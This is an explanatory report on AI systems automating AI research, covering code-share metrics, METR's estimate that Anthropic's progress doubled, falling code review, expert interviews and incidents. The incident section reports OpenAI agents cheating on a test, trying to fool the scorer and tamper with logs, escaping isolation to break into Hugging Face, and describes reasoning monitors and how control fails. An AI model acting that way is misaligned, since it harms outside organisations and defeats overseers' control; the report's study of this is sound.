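Small post-training tasks would suit these experiments, because ten hours on one processor costs at most about $30. They also produce real rule-breaking for the teams to find alongside the planted faults. People are likely to be the main expense, especially at the lower levels of automation, since developers now dislike doing even half of their work without AI. METR is considering making its own trials shorter and better paid, but a short trial would miss the slow loss of skill.

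An experiment with one fixed model would still not show how flaws pass from one model to the next. To study this, each team could use the model it trained in one round to produce training data for the next round. The organisers could then count how many planted faults survived each round and check whether teams that relied more on AI passed on more of them.

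## Company records of automation and the pace of progress

Companies can collect data on a whole research programme from month to month, which no small experiment can do. They also choose what to count and what to publish. Some of their figures measure how much of the work AI systems do and others measure how fast new models improve, and one can rise without the other.

### Code and research output

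Code is the easiest thing to count. A company divides the code that AI systems wrote by all the code it accepted. Anthropic's share had passed 80% by May 2026, and Alphabet says half of Google's new code is AI-generated. Neither figure measures how much faster the company works. A share of 80% could mean that AI writes four-fifths of the same amount of code as before, which would free staff for other work. It could also mean that staff write as much as ever and AI adds four times that amount, which would leave five times as much code to check.

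Most of the AI-written code at Anthropic seems to add to what people used to write, not replace it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from the company's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. With that increase, at most an eighth of today's code can be replacing what people used to write.

Kwa then estimates that coding agents alone more than double what each researcher gets done. This holds in every model he tries, but it assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. The estimate is his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

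In a simplified version of the calculation, a researcher used to split her time evenly between code and everything else, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. In a standard economic formula for this case, her output is the square root of the product of the two amounts. With eight times the code and the same amount of everything else, she gets 2.8 times as much done. Experiments also need computing power. If that matters as much as researchers' output and its amount stays the same, then by the same formula the whole research programme becomes only 1.7 times as fast.

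Readers of Kwa's note on the forum LessWrong questioned what the extra code achieves. One suggested that when code is easy to produce, a team can test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Another supposed that every result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If the other work takes half the time, even instant coding can only double the number of results. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that each result uses at least four times as much code as before.

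### Work that Claude "leads"

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic sorted its AI research and development into levels of automation. At level AL4, Claude leads the work and people supervise it. This level accounted for under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. These figures don't measure how closely people supervise, so the share could rise whether oversight got better or worse.

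Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Errors on borderline work could explain a lot of the increase in the share of work that Claude appears to lead. Suppose the rater wrongly counts a quarter of the work at the level just below as led by Claude. If that level grew from 4% of all work to 60%, Claude's apparent share would rise from 1% to 15% even if Claude led nothing. Random errors cannot explain the increase if the same rater scored both months, because they would have inflated the February figure too. People could check for borderline errors by rating a random sample from each month without knowing which month each item came from.

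The total amount of work also changes. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because AI changes what work a company does. For example, a company's staff might lead 100 projects while Claude leads 35 small extra ones that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude would then lead 26% of all the projects without having taken over any from staff.

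### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI describes its progress by the length of the tasks its systems can do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern" by its own measurements. It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

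The amount of help these systems need matters as much as the length of the task. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. If agents had succeeded at a hypothetical 80% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. A falling intervention rate could mean either that agents make fewer mistakes or that staff have stopped looking for them.

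### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All of these figures describe the work that goes into AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examines how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much of any speed-up is due to AI.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. It did not try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

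METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index uses benchmark results to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees gained access.

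Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

The scale is another source of uncertainty. Nobody can directly observe whether going from hard problems to very hard ones is as large an advance as going from easy to moderate ones, so the index depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed. Stretching the upper end of the scale makes recent progress look faster. Under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

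| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| The same, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The first is that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own index suggests. In the invented units, if its models had gained 13.6 points a year before October 2025, a gain of 19 would be only 1.4 times as much. The second is that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

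The overall judgement also draws on interviews and on evidence that METR could not publish. It applies to well-specified tasks, with March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. Most but not all of the team accepted it. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range reflects the team's judgement rather than a statistical calculation, although thezvi calls it a confidence interval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

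Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 given in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. thezvi observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make a lasting change more plausible.

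### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It believes other factors played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

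So far, AI mostly helps people do research faster. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". This is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work, if the work it leads is mostly less important.

Staff give much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive in October. The Indian Express notes that this is double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and question framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

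Even if the twelvefold figure were right, it would be consistent with a doubling for the company. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments and training runs, speeding up the other half twelvefold makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast.

### Whether computing power explains it

Anthropic's faster progress might simply reflect larger training runs, since developers have long improved their models partly by using more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raised an earlier form of this objection, that Mythos Preview's large gain might have come from an unusual increase in computing power.

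Growth in computing power cannot steepen the trend unless that growth speeds up. If a company quadruples the computing power it uses for training every year, and each quadrupling adds the same number of points, computing power contributes the same amount each year. Suppose this contribution makes up half of ordinary progress. To double the overall pace through computing power alone, the company would have to triple the contribution by multiplying its computing power by 64 every year instead of by 4.

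METR had access to Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. This is a good answer to the objection for training runs, but experiments and research agents also need chips. Some of the gain that METR attributes to AI depends on paying to run more agents, so the estimate does not establish a self-sustaining acceleration, which would have to continue without more computing power.

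It may become harder to separate these causes. Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue pays for more chips. If the computing power used for training starts to grow faster as a result, next year's assessors will find it harder to rule out as a cause.

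### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its conclusions. It accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Without the withheld evidence, readers have mainly the benchmark results, which range from almost no change in pace to nearly a tripling.

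ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the redactions. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions make them harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and that the information is also commercially sensitive. The safety argument has some force, but the secrecy it supports also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Showing the full evidence to a regulator in confidence would meet both concerns. McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

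An earlier report shows how much access can matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. "Not yet 2" and "about 2" both fairly describe that figure, but they would give an official very different impressions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

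METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The assessment therefore provides no evidence on whether safety research is keeping pace with capabilities, which matters as much to the dispute over oversight as the speed of progress.

METR also disclosed its own possible sources of bias. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

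### Whether the measures conflict

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. This finding is consistent with METR's central estimate that the overall pace has doubled, but not with its upper estimate that the pace has tripled. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. AI has then multiplied the pace by 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the overall pace has risen 1.3-fold, and 2.1 if it has tripled.

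Epoch AI's own index is harder to reconcile with a doubling, because the best score on it has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. However, this trend tracks the best released model from any developer, so it leaves out Anthropic's internal models. A company can also speed up without moving the frontier faster. For example, a developer that started ten points behind and caught up in a year would gain 24 points while the frontier gained 14.

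Epoch AI also found that the best scores rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That speedup was about as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, although AI systems contributed far less to research at the time. A near-doubling of the rate of improvement on such an index therefore doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. The argument that AI caused the speedup at Anthropic depends on METR's other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted.

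By contrast, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat. In experiments, agents do much better on problems with a score than on open-ended ones, so benchmark results could well improve while performance on real research does not. But a flat line could also hide progress if staff give harder tasks to better models. Giving every new model the same old tasks would distinguish between these explanations.

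### A step, a change of slope or a smooth rise

A change of slope fits Anthropic's benchmark scores better than a single step does, because the scores of the newer internal models support a lasting shift. A smoothly rising pace fits about as well. If the pace of progress had doubled every 16 months since March 2024, its average in the year after October 2025 would also be 1.9 times its average before. By October 2026, however, the pace would be about 2.5 times that earlier average. Over the following year it would average 3.2 times the earlier average, while after a one-off change of slope it would stay at 1.9 times.

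METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Scores from the next few models would help tell the two shapes apart, provided the benchmarks still contain problems the models cannot solve. Anthropic's benchmarks are already becoming saturated.

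Steady improvement can produce a surge like the rise from 1% to 26% in the share of work that Claude leads, even though it looks much more like a break, because the category has a fixed boundary. Many research tasks may be of middling difficulty, with few very easy or very hard ones. If so, an AI whose ability rises at a constant rate would become able to lead few new tasks at first, then many, then few again. The upper row of the table follows this pattern, using a bell curve for task difficulty. The lower row instead assumes that the share rises by 25 percentage points every six months from February 2026.

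| Share that Claude leads | Aug 2025 | Feb 2026 | Aug 2026 | Feb 2027 | Aug 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability rises steadily | 0.003% | 1% | 26% | 85% | 99.7% |
| Share rises steadily | 0% | 1% | 26% | 51% | 76% |

If the ratings are sound, the increase shows that Claude leads much more of Anthropic's research than it did in February. It doesn't show that Claude's ability jumped or that research sped up in proportion, and two readings can't establish when full automation will happen. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His forecast, like both rows of the table, assumes that the kind of progress that enabled Claude to lead some tasks will also enable it to lead the rest.

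## Incidents and review records

Companies report how much of their research AI systems do, but they publish little about how well people check that work. Some evidence comes from software projects, which record who reviewed each change. More comes from incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had authorised.

### Comments on code

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges it into the main code. Bodkin and colleagues counted these comments in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. To identify AI-written changes, they looked for traces such as the signatures some coding tools leave. By the end, 17% of pull requests had such traces, but the true share is higher because many tools leave none.

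In June 2026, reviewers made less than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. The decline was gradual. For changes without traces of AI, the rate had fallen to 72% of its early 2024 level by October 2025. It then fell to 46% by June, with no monthly drop larger than about eight percentage points.

The counts that Bodkin and colleagues publish also make it possible to work out the number of comments per pull request.

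| Pull requests that a person reviewed | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, trace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in lines | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Most of the decline comes from longer pull requests. Reviewers made about a quarter fewer comments on each one, while the average length rose by 65% for changes without traces of AI and more than doubled for changes with them. The line counts include software-generated files that people rarely read, so some of the extra length may need no attention. Comments are also a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and find nothing to say.

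The group without traces probably contains a lot of AI-written code too, so the similarity between the last two columns doesn't show that reviewers treat AI-written code like any other.

Bodkin and colleagues also looked at accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, which they take as a sign of automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But in repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% in June 2026. Much of the apparent fall therefore comes from newer repositories entering the data.

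### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone at the company, the paper attributes roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

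The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it handled 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the number with written comments from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65. Although its reviewers were doing more than before, the company had reached the limit of review that the invented company with 1,000 staff reaches in month 8.

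Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, and the share that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These figures are useful evidence on the claim of a sharp rise because AI wrote nearly all of the code, although people still decided what to build.

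### Why less review did not mean more reverts

The automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people would have caught, or the human reviews the company dropped may never have caught much. More worryingly, defects may have increased while fewer people noticed them.

Staff revert a change only if someone finds the problem. Suppose 4% of changes used to contain a serious defect, and staff found and reverted half of those, so the revert rate was 2%. If 8% of changes now contain a serious defect and staff find and revert a quarter of those, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share of changes that leave a serious defect in the code has risen from 2% to 6%.

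One of the company's figures fits this explanation. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The extra fixes might have repaired new defects in AI-written code, or old ones that staff now had time to fix. He and his colleagues lacked the records to tell which. Experts could help settle this by closely inspecting a random sample of changes that the company merged without human review, and a similar sample from before it adopted AI.

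The unit of measurement also affects how neglected AI-written code appears. At this company, an AI-authored pull request drew about 9% more human comments than another of the same size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get through review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than people's pull requests. A long pull request can receive more comments than a short one and still have fewer comments per line, the measure Bodkin and colleagues use. Practice also varies between projects, and in the open-source work that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests that people produced together with AI closed without explicit review.

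Human attention is growing more slowly than the amount of code, but nobody has established how much harm this does. The harm could be greater in AI research than in ordinary software, because customers complain when a company ships a serious bug. An experiment with a subtle flaw may still produce a plausible chart, and nobody outside the team will rerun it.

### Staff who no longer read the code

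Some staff at the leading companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing.

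Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption. He places Anthropic on the third step, where automatic reviews check the work and people intervene only for exceptions. He says the company is moving towards the fourth step, where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

These remarks come from a few people, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support an argument, so they can't show how common the practice is. But they suggest that people can stop reading code long before full automation. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led only about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026. Whether oversight suffers depends on what replaces reading, and an incident at OpenAI tested some of the alternatives.

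### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents running on its models could find and exploit software flaws. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data.

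Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

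The agents were trying to get a better score. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked on every task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had reached the answer. They spent days trying to fool the scorer and tried to tamper with logs. This effort gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

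The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. During training, its agents had already found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and some of their attempts to probe the systems around them were rewarded. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in July. If so, the case supports one premise of the sharp-rise argument, that a flaw nobody corrects during training can persist in the finished model, but it doesn't show the flaw passing to a successor.

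The message board made the failure much larger. Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out. On average, about one escapes. There is a 70% chance that at least one agent finds a way out, and if agents share what they find, all 1,200 can then use it. Control can therefore fail abruptly when agents start to communicate, even if no model has improved and research has not sped up.

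### When OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during a training run. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the security incident responders did not learn how serious this was.

OpenAI's technical report describes a second chance to intervene. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal service that stored software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

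The service crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day, which also erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a separate alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. When they told Hugging Face on 20 July, it recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation, which linked the break-in to the activity inside OpenAI.

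The table compares these delays with those in incidents at Anthropic. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with the earliest breach in April.

| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
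| OpenAI agents reach the internet | About 26 May | About 26 May | A few days at most |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal service | 26 June | 27 June | One day |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Up to four months |

In the first two cases, OpenAI was slow to act on problems it had noticed quickly. It took the service offline about 40 days after agents first used it to reach the internet and eight days after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to see warnings and to act on them. Better detection alone would not have helped, because the June alert came within a day and staff let the test continue.

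OpenAI had not required anyone to read the agents' messages or given anyone the authority to act on them. The volume of messages was not the obstacle. The agents exchanged more than 70,000, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), or about 10,000 a day if they all date from the week of the attack. At half a minute each, ten or eleven people reading full time could have kept up, although the agents' cryptic style would have slowed them down.

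The account of these missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's version of the report by Wijk and colleagues gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the investigators did not examine the sighting in May or the week before OpenAI realised what its agents had done. They had good access within their period, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

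### What OpenAI paused and changed

OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July and blocked it completely the next day. By 25 July it had halted all use and training of the model that led the attack and of models derived from it. Four days later it shut down one more version from the same family.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, says the pause lasted two weeks and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Meanwhile, the company moved staff to security and safety work.

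It also now requires staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required someone to show that it was safe to continue. The rule will delay work whenever a false alarm takes longer than 30 minutes to rule out, so staff may come under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly.

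The most important technical change was to expand the use of software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI already ran such monitors on much of its training but not on these tests. It now requires them for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models in the more powerful Astra class, it requires them whenever the model uses tools.

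OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. The estimate is encouraging for automated oversight, but OpenAI made it after studying how the agents involved behaved, and the next group may behave differently.

Such monitors also depend on models continuing to reveal what they are doing in their reasoning. Chan, Winter and colleagues write that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, citing a document that also covers GPT-6's performance on OpenAI's research tasks. If the trend continues, OpenAI will rely more on monitoring while monitoring becomes less dependable.

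### Whether warnings lead to correction

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it did not affect its products or customers' data. The company's response fits the adaptation view, since it tightened its rules and delayed its research after a failure that did limited damage.

But the earlier warnings had much less effect. The sighting in May led to no general response, the June alert did not stop the test, and the repairs in early July held for about three days. OpenAI changed its practices substantially only after its agents had harmed another company. The case is better evidence that companies learn from public harm than that they learn from near misses. This matters if AI systems become capable enough for the first public harm to be severe. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

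These incidents are limited evidence about research automation, because the agents were taking tests or being trained, and no AI system was running a research programme. OpenAI had also switched off protections to measure what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT made this kind of attack more than 100 times less likely. But training and testing are part of AI research, and companies will need to supervise many more agents as they automate the rest of it.

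Published incidents are also a selected sample. The Hugging Face attack came to light partly because it had a victim who could detect it, and an agent that quietly spoils an internal experiment has no such victim. The table omits incidents that nobody has found, so its delays probably make detection look faster than it is. An increase in reports would not prove that oversight was getting worse. If a company ran ten times as many agents and reported five times as many incidents, the rate per agent would have halved.

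A later case gives some idea of how well the August changes worked. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use that gave them access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

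According to the first account, OpenAI responded within five days, far faster than in May. But an agent had got out less than a month after the company resumed its largest training run. Axios reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, OpenAI would have to train models that do not try to get out, or keep stopping its research and fall further behind any competitors that carried on.

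## What experts expect and why they disagree

Nobody has yet observed a company whose research is fully automated, so expectations about one rest partly on judgement. Most of the specialists asked since 2025 take the danger seriously, but they disagree about how far and how fast automation will go, and about what the evidence so far means.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the rest worked for other firms or non-profits.

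Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen saw it as a risk that makes the others worse, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. But 16 of the 25 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 must have had these doubts and still considered automated research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

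These numbers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues found the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", through related conference workshops, and through referrals and contacts from MATS, a training programme in AI safety research that funded the study. People who think the subject is silly rarely write papers about it, and may not give up an hour to discuss it. If half of those invited had been worried, and worried people were four times as likely to accept, 20 of the 25 interviewees would have been worried. Field and colleagues sought out dissenters and do not claim to show a consensus.

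The counts also depend on how a reader interprets the transcripts. Anthropic's Claude sorted them into the categories used in the study's charts, and one person identified the themes. Nobody checked whether a second reader would agree. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research systems for internal use, but according to its results section, ten of the 20 who answered clearly expected this, and six more said it depends.

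### Companies, universities and red lines

Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. All the company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly at work. A PhD student said academics who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

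People inside the companies see unreleased models, and one recalled several years of objections that turned out to be false. But people who believe in rapid AI progress are also more likely to join these companies, which need to impress investors. Academics have less to gain from bold predictions, although one professor said that their colleagues take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. Views don't always follow this divide, since one company researcher expected gradual change and a professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

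Fifteen interviewees, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to research, and often expected the choosing to be harder to automate. In later experiments, agents did well on problems with a score and badly on open-ended ones, which fits this expectation.

The interviewers also asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Interviewees were split on the idea, and even supporters saw problems. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a system could reach it without being dangerous. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody knows how to measure it, and the term could loosely cover even a compiler that optimises code. One company researcher called verification "a nightmare". Another interviewee worried that a limit would block useful work if set too early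 and be useless if set too late.

Several sceptics preferred mandatory reporting, which could change with the technology. But reporting would only postpone the decision about which findings should stop the work.

### How both sides can explain the same evidence

Toner and colleagues report on a day-and-a-half workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The report's contributors include a researcher from the AI Futures Project, which has published a scenario of very fast progress. Kapoor, who sees AI as a normal technology, took part in the discussions. Participants often talked past one another because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed.

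| Model | What happens as AI takes over tasks | People's part in research |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next, and obstacles soon fall | Shrinks towards nothing |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more, but its gains are too small to sustain the acceleration | Shrinks, while capability levels off |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI cannot do limit the overall pace | Remains close |
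| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do | Remains central, even if progress is fast |

The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is consistent with every row. The rise could be the start of an explosion, or it could be early growth that later fizzles out. Claude may have taken over the easy tasks and be about to reach the hard ones, or staff may have moved on to new work that the measure doesn't capture.

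Toner and colleagues give two examples of evidence that each side can interpret differently. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Those who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict a quick improvement once it was fixed. When AI takes over more tasks, people who expect fast progress think this will speed up the automation of the rest. Those who expect slow progress can reply that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner.

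Neither side is unreasonable, since some obstacles do disappear and others last. But a regulator can't act on a view that fits any result until its holders say what would prove it wrong. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees for such evidence, and 22 of the transcripts include discussion of it. One PhD student wanted to see an AI system invent a new training method and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. The same student expected AI to make the initial training of models significantly more efficient within one or two years, a prediction people can check by autumn 2027.

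### Forecasts and their definitions

A predicted date for automated AI research means little without a definition of the term. Field and colleagues asked about AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to building leading models, which coding assistants arguably did already. Eth and Davidson used a much stricter definition, systems that can replace any remote research worker at the companies that build such models. The same forecaster could reasonably expect these two milestones to arrive years apart.

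Toner and colleagues report that OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A company can set such a target to motivate staff or impress investors, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast from someone with nothing to gain. The target is also unclear about whether people would still choose what to research.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is one detailed scenario, not a probability estimate. In Field and colleagues' summary, it starts in 2027 with AI systems doing research tasks under human direction. The systems then run whole research programmes and finally improve themselves faster than people can follow, reaching superintelligence before the year ends.

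Forecasts can also extend a measured trend. In 2025, a company researcher told Field and colleagues that they planned on the assumption that AI's time horizon doubles about every four months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If it doubles every four months, it would take a little over 13 months to go from a model with a 16-hour horizon to one that completes half of the tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, and fails the other half. At seven months per doubling, the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025, it would take about two years.

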